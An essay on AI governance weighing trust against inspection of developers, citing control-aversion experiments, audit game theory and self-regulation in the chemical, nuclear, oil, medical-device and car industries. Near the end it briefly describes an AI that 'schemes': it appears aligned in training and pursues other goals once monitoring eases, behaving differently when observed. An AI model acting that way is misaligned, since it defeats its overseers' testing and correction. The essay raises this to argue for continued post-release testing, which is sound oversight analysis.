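Falk and Kosfeld asked agents how they felt about the minimum. Most of those who reacted badly saw it as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom to choose. If the problem is distrust, a regulator could reduce it by inspecting every company on the same schedule, so that a visit doesn't imply suspicion of any one company. A universal rule limits autonomy as much as a targeted one, though, so if the problem is lost autonomy, it would help more to let companies choose how they meet a standard.

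People can also infer from control what others are like. An agent may reason that a principal who sets a minimum must have met many selfish agents, and then see less reason to be generous when others aren't. Rules may also change how people see the decision, so that what felt like a duty becomes a transaction. These explanations could all be partly true, and the game's results don't separate them well.

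The opposing account is based on self-interest alone. People cheat when the gain exceeds the expected punishment, so monitoring reduces cheating by raising the expected punishment. Kessler and Leider note that the ratio of supervisors to employees rose in many developed countries between 1960 and 1995. That increase would be odd if control usually reduced effort.

### Evidence from paid work

In *Is There a 'Hidden Cost of Control' in Naturally-Occurring Markets?*, Landry, Lange and colleagues (2011) looked for hidden costs of control outside the laboratory, using data from nearly 3,000 households. They compared workers who received unconditional gifts with workers whose rewards depended on conditions, on outcomes including productivity and dollars raised. They found little support for hidden costs. Workers did return kindness with effort, but they worked hardest when the reward was conditional.

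This finding is encouraging for people who want to pay for results, but it bears less directly on inspection, because workers can gain from a conditional reward but mostly stand to lose from an audit. It would apply best to schemes such as government purchasing limited to certified software.

A field experiment published in 2024 resembled inspection more closely. The researchers hired 693 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, without telling them that they were in a study. Each worker earned a flat dollar for typing in five details from each of 20 photographs of lacrosse matches. Workers could skip a photograph by declaring it unreadable. Everyone then got a second set. Half did it on the same terms, and the others learned that a computer would check how many photographs they skipped and that they would lose the dollar if they skipped more than eight.

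The check cut the number of correctly completed photographs by 5.5%, compared with what those workers would probably have done without it. They skipped fewer photographs but made nearly 17% more errors. An employer who tracked only skipped photographs would have thought the rule was working. This suggests that employers may not notice the harm because it affects work they don't measure, which would be one answer to the puzzle about supervisors.

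The loss was also concentrated in difficult work. Workers under the check got 20.5% fewer right on the hardest third of the photographs and 8.3% fewer on the middle third. On the easiest third there was no significant difference. For a software company, the easy work is perhaps running a standard bias test, and the hard work is finding out why the hiring tool marks down an unusual job title.

The researchers deliberately made the check easy to evade, to see the harm of monitoring without much of its benefit. Anyone could avoid both effort and punishment by typing nonsense. They also introduced the check partway through a job, when it may have looked like an accusation, and each set took only about seven minutes. A worker who joins a firm that has always had checks might react differently.

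Even so, the lacrosse workers skipped fewer photographs once they knew that a computer was counting. Similarly, in an experiment in Kenya, researchers made the monitoring of remote workers more visible without changing their pay or the monitoring technology. The workers did better on the monitored parts of the job, although they were not paid directly for those parts.

### Different people under the same monitoring

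Much of the disagreement between studies of control probably comes from averaging over people who react differently. Nagin, Rebitzer, Sanders and Taylor (2002) varied how closely an American telemarketing company monitored 768 call-centre employees who phoned potential donors (described in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators*). Some employees cheated much more when monitoring fell, as the self-interest account predicts, but many didn't take advantage of it at all.

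The employees who cheated more tended to be those who saw their employer as unfair or uncaring. In its summary of the trial, Innovation Growth Lab puts the difference in response between opportunistic and other employees at 78%, measured by the ratio of bad calls to good ones. Perhaps unfair treatment made people feel entitled to cheat, or perhaps people who cheat prefer to think badly of their employer. The trial doesn't easily show which explanation is right, because the researchers varied the monitoring but not the employer's fairness.

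In the lacrosse experiment, researchers sorted workers by how long they had spent on the first set, when nobody was checking. The check reduced output by 8.7% among those who had spent longer, and so seemed to care more, but had no significant effect among the others.

An employer therefore faces a trade-off between deterring some workers and discouraging others, and its best policy depends on how many of each it has. Average performance isn't always the right measure, though. The check on the lacrosse workers reduced the number of both very poor and very good performers. If ten companies each build powerful AI systems and most of the danger comes from the most careless one, a government might reasonably accept slightly worse work from the other nine in exchange for better work from that one. The case for trust is stronger where the best performers matter most, for example if one company's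 safety research will protect everyone.

### From a worker to a company

The participants in these experiments were individuals who spent their own time or money. An AI developer is a group of people with different jobs, and a regulator who inspects it doesn't employ them.

The engineers resemble the experiments' participants most closely. Much of the work a developer needs from them is difficult, hard to measure and partly voluntary, such as looking for failures that no test covers or reporting a worrying result that nobody asked about. The lacrosse result suggests that compliance tasks could crowd out this work. It may also have little formal protection, since all 12 of the safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded scored 10% or less on having a process to find unlisted risks.

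But an outside audit may be a sign that the state distrusts a company. It isn't a sign that managers distrust their engineers, and an engineer who shares the state's worry could welcome it. An auditor who asks for test results gives the engineer a reason to insist on running the tests when a manager wants to ship. In Kessler and Leider's terms, such an engineer has asked for the restriction. Internal monitoring, such as software that logs how long staff spend on each safety review, is much closer to what the experiments tested and more likely to cause resentment.

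The deterrence account fits directors and senior executives better, because they decide with other people's money, under pressure from investors and competitors, and lawyers advise them on what a breach would cost. The best example is the polluting plants in Gujarat, which cut emissions when auditors started telling the regulator the truth. But those plants had shown little sign of a norm of voluntary restraint beforehand, so Kessler and Leider's first condition probably didn't hold and there was little goodwill to lose.

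A company can also fall back to the legal minimum even if nobody there feels insulted. If a law requires one bias test a year, a software company that ran four might drop to one because the law now defines what counts as careful, and a court is unlikely to blame it for meeting that standard. Fines for breaking one's own safety framework, as in California's SB 53, similarly give companies a reason to promise less. The result looks like control aversion, but it would be fixed by raising the minimum or giving credit for exceeding it, not by apologies or friendlier inspectors.

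The economist Bruno Frey argued in 1993 that monitoring backfires mainly in personal relationships, where it signals a breach of trust. If he is right, it is less likely to backfire between a regulator and a large developer than between a manager and a colleague. The lacrosse workers are some evidence against him, because they had never met their employer and still reacted badly to monitoring. Reactions may also depend on where people grew up, which is why researchers have compared East and West Germans.

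AI developers seem to meet the first of the four conditions at least partly. The 2023 White House commitments were a non-binding agreement to make an effort, much like the promise to give 40 units, and companies have since published incident reports that no federal law required. Developers that signed the September accord also agreed to outside auditors, so one-sided control should do less harm than it would under a law they had opposed. It is still unclear whether the auditors will be strict enough to force much from a careless company. On the fourth condition, large developers routinely impose security checks on their own suppliers, which might make them less inclined to see an inspection as an insult.

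These are analogies, and nobody seems to have tested them. No experiment has randomly assigned AI developers to inspection or trust and compared their safety work. There are only about a dozen leading developers, so such an experiment could detect only a very large effect. It might be feasible with companies that sell hiring software, because there are many more of them. A government could audit a random half of these companies, then have independent testers check all of them for flaws the audits didn't cover. If the audited companies had more of those flaws, that would be evidence of a hidden cost of control in companies.

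## How often a trusted developer still needs checking

Even if inspection reduces goodwill somewhat, a buyer or regulator still has to decide how much to inspect. Suppose the hiring-software company has promised to run a full bias test before every update. They could ask to see the results of every test, ask for one in five, or take the company's word each time. Economists usually approach such a choice by asking what the company would gain and lose by breaking its promise.

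### What the company weighs

A company that skips the test gains g from saved staff time and an earlier release. With probability q, someone checks whether the company ran the test, and a check exposes the breach with probability d. The breach can also come out in other ways, such as through an employee or a journalist, with probability s. If it is discovered, the company pays a fine F and loses business worth R because customers stop trusting it. Breaking its word also harms the company internally by an amount i, even if nobody finds out, because engineers might resign or managers might feel ashamed.

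The breach stays hidden only if both the check and the other routes miss it. If the two are independent, the chance of discovery is

D = 1 − (1 − qd)(1 − s),

and the company keeps its promise when

g ≤ D × (F + R) + i.

Suppose the company gains $100,000 by skipping the test and loses $500,000 if it is found out. Suppose also that a check catches a skipped test 80% of the time (d = 0.8) and that the chance of a leak is 5% (s = 0.05). If breaking its word has no internal cost to the company, the total chance of being found out (D) has to be at least 20%, which requires checking about one update in five. If the internal cost is $50,000, checking about one update in fifteen is enough. If it is $75,000, no checks are needed, because the expected loss from a leak is $25,000, which offsets the rest of the gain.

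| Internal cost of breaking its word (i) | Share of updates to check when g = 10 | Share of updates to check when g = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| 7.5 | 0 | 0.26 |

When the gain from skipping the test doubles, the share of updates to check rises by about 0.26 in every row. The company that needed no checks now needs one on about every fourth update, although its people are as conscientious as before. A buyer who has trusted a supplier for years should therefore reconsider how often to check its work when the supplier wins a huge contract with a tight deadline.

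Outsiders can't easily observe i, and some of the experiments on monitoring suggest that checking may lower it. Light checking could then be worse than none. For example, the company with an i of 7.5 behaves well unchecked when g is 10. If being checked reduced its i to 0, checking fewer than one update in five would lead it to break its promise.

### Bigger fines or better checks

Doubling the chance of discovery encourages compliance as much as doubling the company's total loss if it is caught. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* uses a simpler version of the condition and concludes that governments should rely more on detection than on fines. One reason to agree is that the fine is only part of the loss. If the fine F is 10 and the other losses R are 40, doubling the fine raises the company's expected loss by a fifth, while doubling the chance of discovery doubles it.

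Repeated audits also raise the chance of catching a fault. In an example from the same work, an auditor inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls each year and notices a fault in an inspected control 80% of the time. The chance of catching a particular fault is then 32% in one year and about 69% over three. Repetition helps only with faults that last, such as a missing procedure. A biased update may have rejected thousands of applicants and been replaced before the next audit.

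The condition also assumes that a government can set q, but in practice the auditor chooses how often to check and would rather not pay to inspect a company that always complies. Suppose a check costs the auditor 1 and catching a breach is worth 10 to it. With d at 0.8, checking is worthwhile only if the company breaks its promise more than 12.5% of the time. In theory, the company ends up breaking its promise at about that rate, and the auditor checks one update in five. If the government then doubles what the company loses if caught, from 50 to 100, the auditor can cut its checks to about 7% of updates, and the company still breaks its promise 12.5% of the time.

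Game theorists call this the "paradox of penalties". *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) finds the same pattern in a game between a "solver" and its auditor, where a larger penalty for the solver makes audits rarer and only the auditor's payoffs affect how often the solver behaves well. Other researchers have disputed whether the paradox holds when players deal with each other repeatedly or when there are more than two of them. The paradox is still a reason to fix the number of checks by law, or to pay auditors for accuracy, as in Gujarat, instead of just raising fines. Rewarding inspectors can also affect violations in unexpected ways, so a government would want to try it on a small scale first.

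### Trust as less frequent checking

A buyer who deals with the same company for years can use its record to decide how often to check it. *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (Han, Perret and Powers, 2020) studied this with evolutionary game theory, in which simulated players tend to copy the strategies that earn most. Pairs of players meet about 50 times. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the other gets −1. A player who checks what the other did loses 0.25 that round.

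The strategy "tit-for-tat" checks every round and copies the other player's last move. Han and colleagues added a player who does the same until the other has cooperated a set number of times more than it has cheated, in this case three. After that, the player cooperates and checks one round in four, but returns to tit-for-tat if it catches the other cheating. Over 50 rounds with an honest partner, checking reduces tit-for-tat's payoff by 12.5 and the trusting player's by about 3.7.

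The trusting strategy was the most common when the cost of checking was low or moderate, up to about 0.3. Players generally cooperated more when this strategy was available. When the cost was much higher, players who always cheated took over.

One danger is a developer who behaves well only until checks become rare. Han and colleagues included an exploiter who cooperates for three rounds and then always cheats. How much the exploiter gains depends on how often the trusting player still checks and how long the two interact. The payoffs in the table follow from their formulas but leave out what the exploiter spends on its own checks.

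| Rounds in total | Chance of a check once trusted | Average rounds of cheating before discovery | Payoff from cheating after the third round | Payoff from staying honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 4 | 4 | 8 | 47 |
| 50 | 1 in 25 | 21 | 43 | 47 |
| 20 | 1 in 4 | 4 | 8 | 17 |
| 20 | 1 in 25 | 13 | 25 | 17 |

If the players expect 50 rounds, checking one round in 25 makes honesty slightly more profitable than cheating. If they expect 20 rounds, cheating is more profitable at that rate of checking. In the simulations, players who trusted too readily lost out to exploiters, and when checks cost little, this excess trust reduced cooperation overall. Exploiters also did best when the stakes were multiplied by 1,000 and dealings were short.

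Han and colleagues assume that the exploiter knows exactly when its partner relaxes, which they call the worst case. A regulator could make the timing harder to know by not announcing when a company has earned lighter inspection, though the company would probably notice the missing visits.

Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, define trust as a drop in checking, so they can measure it without asking anyone how they feel. They also let players make honest mistakes. After one slip, two tit-for-tat players can keep retaliating for many rounds, because each copies the other's last move. A trusting player often doesn't notice the slip, so cooperation continues. In the game with the strongest temptation to cheat, the trusting strategies helped cooperation most when players slipped 2 or 3% of the time. Checking even less, at 1 round in 25, reduced cooperation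 in that game but increased it in games with less temptation.

These are simulations with fixed rules. In the Perret model, a player that loses trust never regains it, and the researchers set the checking rate instead of letting players adjust it. A little laboratory evidence suggests that people behave similarly. In one trust experiment that Perret and colleagues cite, participants checked less when information cost money and in later rounds.

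### When reputation is enough

The lost trust R could in principle deter a company even without official checks. Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) modelled this in *Trust or Check?*, with users who choose whether to adopt an AI system and how often to check it, and developers who build either safe or unsafe systems. In their main example, a developer earns 4 each time someone uses its system. Making the system safe costs it 0.5, and the penalty for an unsafe system is only 0.1.

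If users never check, an unsafe developer makes 3.9 a round and a safe one makes 3.5. A user who checks leaves after the first bad round, so over ten rounds the unsafe developer averages only 0.39 a round from that user. On these numbers, a developer earns more by being safe as long as about one user in nine checks. The other eight get a safe product without paying for checks, so everyone has a reason to leave the checking to someone else.

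When the cost of checking was low, the simulated developers quickly began building safe systems. At a cost of 0.5, users checked less, developers exploited them, users checked more, and the cycle repeated. At a cost of 1, a quarter of the benefit from a safe system, most users stopped checking. Developers then built unsafe systems, and users stopped using the technology. Bashir and colleagues found that wide use of safe systems was stable only if the penalty for an unsafe system exceeded the cost of safety, because once every user trusts the developers, only the penalty deters developers from building unsafe systems.

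The model probably overstates how well reputation works, since its users recognise an unsafe system after using it once. Its developers are also either always safe or always unsafe, so none of them can win trust and then abuse it.

Reputation can replace official checks only if some customers can recognise a breach and have a better supplier to move to. The developer must also expect enough future business from them to outweigh what it would gain from a breach now. Finally, the people harmed must be customers, or their complaints must reach customers. The hiring tool doesn't meet this last condition for bias, because rejected applicants aren't the software company's customers. In the market for the most capable models, a customer who leaves one developer has only a few others to choose from, and may have no reason to think they are more careful.

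People can still care about their reputation when little money is at stake. Brent Fisse and John Braithwaite interviewed executives of large corporations that had been through scandals. Bad publicity had seldom seriously hurt profits, but the executives cared deeply about it and valued their good name for its own sake.

### Persuasion first, then escalation

A regulator that doesn't know how reluctant a company is to break its word can find out by trusting it and seeing what happens. This is roughly the idea behind Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992). The regulator begins with advice and persuasion. If that fails, it escalates to a warning letter, then civil fines, prosecution, suspension of the company's licence and finally revocation. They draw these steps as a pyramid because the regulator should rarely need the ones near the top. When the company starts to cooperate,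 the regulator moves back down.

The political scientist John Scholz treated regulation as a repeated prisoner's dilemma between selfish players, in which tit-for-tat tends to do well. John Braithwaite's fieldwork in coal mines, drug companies and nursing homes suggested that many managers also wanted to do the right thing. For example, two otherwise bad nursing homes kept residents who had run out of money, at a substantial loss. Treating such managers as likely criminals can insult them and waste their goodwill, but trusting everyone invites the selfish ones to cheat.

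Ayres and Braithwaite cite Chester Bowles, who worked in the American price-control office during the Second World War. He concluded that 20% of firms would obey any rule and 5% would try to evade it. The other 75% would probably comply, but only if they believed the government would punish the 5%. These were one official's impressions, but on his figures, punishment matters mostly because it encourages the 75% to comply.

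The middle steps matter because a regulator that can only shut a company down will rarely dare to, and companies know this. If delay carries no penalty, companies also have a reason to put off complying and negotiate. Ayres and Braithwaite want penalties and the frequency of inspections to rise with each refusal, so that companies no longer benefit from delay. For the largest AI developers, the fines of up to $1 million in California's SB 53 would be a low step on such a pyramid. If a developer had a 20% chance of being caught, its expected fine would be at most $200,000 per violation.

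A friendly inspector may also learn more. In American and Australian nursing homes, staff tipped off inspectors during almost every inspection, and managers sometimes pointed out problems that head office had refused to pay to fix. Inspectors who acted like police heard much less. A cooperative style can therefore raise d, which reduces the number of checks a regulator needs.

The approach depends heavily on catching the first breach. Suppose a regulator wrongly assumes that the hiring-software company has an internal cost of 5 and checks 7% of its updates. If the true cost is 0, the company will skip every test, and the regulator will find out about only one breach in ten. It could stay at the bottom of the pyramid for years, believing that persuasion works. Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really responsive regulation*, note that researchers have studied at length how inspectors negotiate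 on site, and ask what enforcement theories offer regulators facing problems like detection.

Persuasion also works poorly with companies that a regulator will deal with only once, and the regulator needs some moral authority. *Consequences of tit-for-tat enforcement* (2019) proposes that escalation works better when the regulator has built up the capacity to align the law with people's sense of right and wrong. That is still a hypothesis, and Ayres and Braithwaite presented their strategy as one too. Their fieldwork established that the different motives exist, but not how common each is.

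### Where the calculation breaks down for AI

A company can't lose more than it is worth, so beyond a certain point the threat of punishment stops growing with the harm. A system that deters most breaches and compensates the victims of the others may be acceptable for a hiring tool, but not when one breach could kill thousands of people. Scholz counted it as a strength of tit-for-tat that a persistent cheat exploits the regulator only once, but for catastrophic harms the regulator would need to check every time, before release. Even then, a check that finds 80% of breaches would miss one in five.

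Trusting a developer because of its record assumes that the future will resemble the past, but AI developers keep changing what they sell. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that a model can gain abilities after training, for instance when a company lets it reason for longer or connects it to tools. A clean record is still some evidence that the developer runs the tests it promises, but its product would need close checking again after each major change. If a developer makes several such changes a year, trusting it may never save much effort.

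Competition raises g, because a developer that skips a month of testing might release its model before its rivals. In the worked example, checking every update gives a D of 0.81, so the expected cost of discovery is at most 40.5. If a race pushed g from 10 to 50, no amount of checking would deter a company with an internal cost below 9.5. Deterring it would require a higher cost of discovery or someone able to block the release. Races may also reduce R, since a company that expects to win the whole market, or to go bankrupt, has less reason to protect its future business.

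Some breaches are nearly impossible to see. A developer might quietly run fewer attempts to break its own model, or stop a test early when the results look bad. If a check exposes a breach only 10% of the time, a company with no scruples would skip the required testing even if someone checked every update. Ansari reviewed 20 ways of monitoring, verifying and enforcing rules on AI systems in use. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use, but they are ready only if the company running the system cooperates. For hidden breaches, it may help more to protect the employees who know about them. In the worked example, raising s from 0.05 to 0.2 would make checks unnecessary, even for a company with no scruples.

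The condition also assumes that the developer knows it is cutting a corner. A well-meaning developer may not know what its model is doing, as OpenAI didn't when its agents attacked Hugging Face. Someone then has to check to find out, however honest the developer is. If a developer's tests miss 20 of 100 serious flaws, an outside team using different methods might find 10 of the 20, while one that repeats the developer's tests would probably find none.

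Fining a developer for every flaw found would discourage it from looking for more. It would be better to fine developers for hiding flaws and to respond to reported flaws with help first, as Ayres and Braithwaite suggest.

The model might also behave differently when observed. Perret and colleagues compare the player who cheats once trusted to an AI system that "schemes", meaning it appears to share its developers' goals during training and pursues different ones once they stop watching closely. If that happened, the developer's sincerity would be no evidence of safety, and an audit of the developer's paperwork would find nothing wrong. Someone would have to keep testing the model after release, in ways it couldn't easily distinguish from ordinary use.

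## What happened in industries that let makers certify themselves

Regulators in several older industries have had to decide how far to rely on what makers say about their own products. Their experience is harder to interpret than a laboratory game, because nobody randomly assigned industries to trust or inspection. But it covers decades, real money and companies with legal teams, which the games can't reproduce.

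### A chemical industry code without penalties

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so one company's carelessness hurt even the careful companies. In 1989 the industry's American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of ten principles and six codes that every member had to adopt.

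Each year, members assessed their own progress and their chief executives signed the results. The association required no outside check. It could expel members but had never done so, and one board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The codes also prescribed activities rather than results. One required "ongoing reduction" of waste without saying how much, so a company could in principle comply by using less paper in its offices. An AI safety framework that lets the developer set its own thresholds has much the same weakness.

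King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used emissions that 3,606 factories, belonging to about 1,500 firms, had to report to the federal government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Large factories usually emit more, so King and Lenox estimated what a factory of each size would normally emit in its line of business that year, and compared:

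relative emissions = actual weighted emissions − emissions expected for that size, sector and year.

A factory with a positive score is dirtier than its peers, and a firm improves when the average score of its factories falls.

The firms that joined Responsible Care were already dirtier than their peers, as well as larger and better known. After joining, they improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant in a stricter analysis of how each firm changed when it joined or left, but few firms did either, so that analysis relied on little data. The safest reading is that the programme didn't speed up its members' improvement, though it may not have slowed it either.

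Over the same period, the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half, so the association could truthfully have advertised a large improvement. But its members improved no faster after 1990 than before, while other firms began improving faster. Likewise, if AI companies report better safety results after signing a voluntary code, the useful comparison is with companies that didn't sign.

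King and Lenox suggest that a company with a bad record could join to look like everyone else and, after an accident, point to the code as proof that it hadn't been negligent. The TRUSTe privacy seal had a similar attraction for bad websites. Alternatively, members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier. Emissions are also only one of the things the codes cover.

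The evidence on accidents is more favourable. Economists who studied 2,963 American chemical plants between 1988 and 2001 estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, less than a quarter of the first figure.

Accidents damage a company's own plant and injure its workers, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. That might be why a code without penalties seems to have done more about accidents than about emissions. If so, voluntary AI schemes should work best against failures that hurt the developer, such as the theft of its model weights, and worst against harms to outsiders, such as the hiring tool's bias.

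### Adding auditors to the code

From 2005, the chemical association required its members to get outside certification. Accredited auditors visited each member's headquarters and a sample of its plants, and every member had to finish its first round by the end of 2007. Many people want something similar for AI companies that currently assess themselves.

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They measured how much members' emissions changed after certification began and subtracted the change at plants outside the programme, to remove the effect of anything that affected the whole industry. The published version found no statistically discernible effect on average. An earlier draft by Vidovic and colleagues contains hints that members did better than non-members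 in 2009 and 2010, so the benefit may have come late, but the evidence is thin. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on accidents either.

These results don't count against auditors in general. The chemical auditors certified that a company had a system for managing its safety and environmental work, just as an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor does for AI, but they didn't hold the company to any level of emissions. They may also have been checking that companies did what the law already required. According to Vidovic and colleagues, government rules covered 13% of the original Responsible Care activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002.

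Other research on certified management systems is mixed. Two of the more careful studies of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, found that certified facilities cut their pollution more than uncertified ones. Certification might help in some settings, but the chemical industry's experience suggests that adding auditors to a code without targets may not help much.

### Nuclear inspectors who work for the industry

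After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, American utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their own plants. Membership is voluntary, but every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs. INPO monitors operating data continuously and sends teams to each site. According to slides by James Ellis, a former head of INPO, the evaluations use tough language and numerical grades, and some evaluators come from other utilities.

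INPO keeps its evaluations out of the newspapers, but chief executives must attend a meeting to discuss them, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). The chairman of one utility said he always knew what was happening at his company's two nuclear reactors but knew less about two of its coal units.

In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), the chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator, told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". This is an odd kind of trust in an industry, because the companies accept much closer inspection from one another than the state imposes.

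Nuclear utilities have unusually strong reasons to police one another. A serious accident at one plant could close the others. American law also makes reactor operators share the cost of a large accident, so each in effect insures the rest. Devanney, a blogger who is scathing about the NRC, argues that this shared liability prompted the utilities to act, and that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. INPO's grades also affect insurance rates, so a bad evaluation can cost a plant money even though the public never sees it.

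INPO's other source of power is the regulator, the NRC. INPO has twice given the NRC its assessment of a member, and in one case the NRC inspected the plant and ordered it to shut down. King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", and suggest that Responsible Care had no such regulator behind it. Rees also noted that regulation reduced competition between utilities. Utilities could probably share lessons without losing customers to each other, which is less true of AI developers.

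Camacho reports that the United States hasn't had a nuclear accident since INPO's creation, and that a 1998 modelling study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns. But INPO's effect on safety is hard to isolate, because every operator joined, leaving no non-members for comparison, and because federal regulation, training and technology also changed over those decades. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place, an INPO executive, gives the utilities most of the credit.

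Safety and profit also tend to go together at a working reactor. Place told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. But an AI developer that spends another month testing a model usually just delays the release.

INPO may also be harder to sustain when newcomers arrive. Dozens of organisations, many started by technology entrepreneurs, want to build new types of reactor in the United States. In April 2026, only one of the nine companies in a government pilot programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. Place said INPO was talking to many others, and another of the nine hoped to join within the year. A spokesman for a third said it was too early to commit before the NRC had decided how it would oversee very small commercial reactors.

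Meanwhile the NRC plans to inspect existing plants less often, and its chair justifies this partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture. The government would then rely more on self-regulation just as some new companies hesitate to take part in it. The AI industry already has this problem, because companies other than the most active members of its safety association can also build capable models.

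### What the oil industry chose instead

American offshore drillers faced a similar shared risk but organised themselves differently. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which investigated the 2010 spill, found that their trade association, the American Petroleum Institute, had led the industry's effort to persuade the regulator not to require complete safety management systems. The institute preferred voluntary recommended practices, and it also opposed changes to incident reporting that would have helped to identify risks.

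At the time of the spill, the federal government had no meaningful rules on cementing a well or testing the cement, although the cement is critical to keeping a deepwater well under control. Some of the companies involved were already used to stricter systems in the North Sea and Canada. The United States made safety management systems compulsory only after the blowout, almost two decades after Britain adopted its version.

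The commission concluded that industry self-policing can supplement government oversight but can't replace it. It didn't recommend copying INPO wholesale, but it thought the same logic applied. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* quotes the commission's remark that an industry's reputation, and perhaps its survival, depends on its lowest-performing members. The rest of the oil industry learned this only after one company's misfortune.

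### Factories that promise to police themselves

The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find, report and fix their own violations. Some also commit to regular self-policing. In *Making Self-Regulation More than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied which companies keep that promise, using a sample of American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003.

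Facilities were more likely to keep their promises when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely when they had made those promises under an explicit threat of punishment. Ruvinsky's *Virtue or Else* sums this up as regulators' "watchful eyes" mattering more than their "shaking fists", but it also quotes a researcher who says there is plenty of evidence that large penalties improve compliance.

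Firms with a history of poor compliance were significantly less likely to keep their promises, and Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can't replace enforcement that relies on deterrence. In a related paper, they found that self-policing can help firms with good records but probably won't improve firms with a history of trouble, according to strategy+business' *The Benefit of Self-Regulation Policies*.

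This is a problem for regulators, because self-regulation helps least with the firms they most want help with. It could still be useful if regulators offer self-policing only to firms with good records and spend inspectors' time on the rest. The factories weren't threatened at random, so the finding about threats may partly reflect which kinds of factory get threatened. The White House accord followed months of incidents and a Federal Trade Commission investigation, so it probably resembles a promise made under pressure more than a spontaneous one. Short and Toffel's evidence suggests that what happens next will depend a good deal on whether anyone keeps monitoring the companies.

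### The FDA's attempt to approve developers

The closest thing to a government experiment in trusting software developers was the Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot, which the FDA, the American regulator of medical devices, launched in 2017. The FDA had found its product-by-product reviews poorly suited to software, which is updated far more often than physical devices are. *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, describes the idea as approving products according to how much regulators trust the manufacturer.

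The FDA would first appraise the company, including its testing, complaint handling and cybersecurity. A company that did well would get a shorter review of each product, or perhaps none for low-risk ones, and would then share data on how its products performed in use. Under a similar scheme, the hiring-software company would undergo one thorough examination of how it works, and could then release most updates without asking anyone.

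The pilot ended in September 2022 without becoming a permanent programme. FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) gives several reasons, most of them about the law and the pilot's size. The FDA limited the pilot to nine companies because a federal paperwork law requires special approval before an agency asks ten or more the same questions. It could use only one legal route to market, which left few devices to test. It couldn't compel companies to provide extra information, and any conditions it set for a participant's device would also have applied to similar devices from companies outside the pilot.

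The FDA had not fixed its criteria before the first appraisals of companies, and the results were too vague to support decisions about products. Medium-length summaries of the appraisals raised more questions than they answered for the agency's reviewers, who needed either a brief statement that the company had passed or a detailed report. The appraisers learned more from measurements of things like defects and security problems over time than from reading a company's procedures.

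The FDA found that even a good appraisal of a company could not replace separate reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices, and that such reviews were especially valuable for novel and higher-risk ones. It could not yet say for which low-risk devices an appraisal alone would be enough. It still thought that appraising a company once could avoid repeating the same questions for every product, and asked for new legislation to allow this.

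Too few devices went through the pilot to measure safety, so it didn't show that trusted developers make unsafe software. It does suggest where trust can save effort. A regulator could examine the hiring-software company's testing habits once, but somebody would still need to check whether a new version of the tool ranks applicants fairly.

### Cars on two continents

In the United States, carmakers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards and sell them without asking for approval. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) buys and tests some cars, investigates defects and can order recalls. In the European Union, a national authority must approve each type of car before sale, after tests that an official or an approved laboratory carries out or witnesses. The maker pays for the testing and can choose which country to apply in, and approval from one member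 state is valid in all of them.

Road deaths are hard to compare because they also depend on speed limits, seat belts, drinking, the size of cars and how far people drive. A 2015 study by American and Swedish researchers, funded by the car industry, instead compared injury risk in vehicles that met American or European standards. European-standard cars did better in frontal and side crashes, and American-standard cars did better in rollovers. Because the study compared the standards themselves, it is little help in deciding whether the maker or the state should check that cars meet them. Nobody seems to have separated the two effects well.

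Makers can only certify a product against a written standard, and the United States has had no federal safety standard specifically for software that steers a car while the driver supervises. Tesla could therefore release a test version of its "Full Self-Driving" software to American customers in 2020, when European rules did not allow it. Americans got the technology earlier, and NHTSA looked for problems afterwards. In December 2023, after a long investigation of crashes, Tesla recalled about two million cars to add stronger warnings to Autopilot, its simpler driver-assistance system. Makers of AI products that have no agreed standard likewise have nothing definite to certify.

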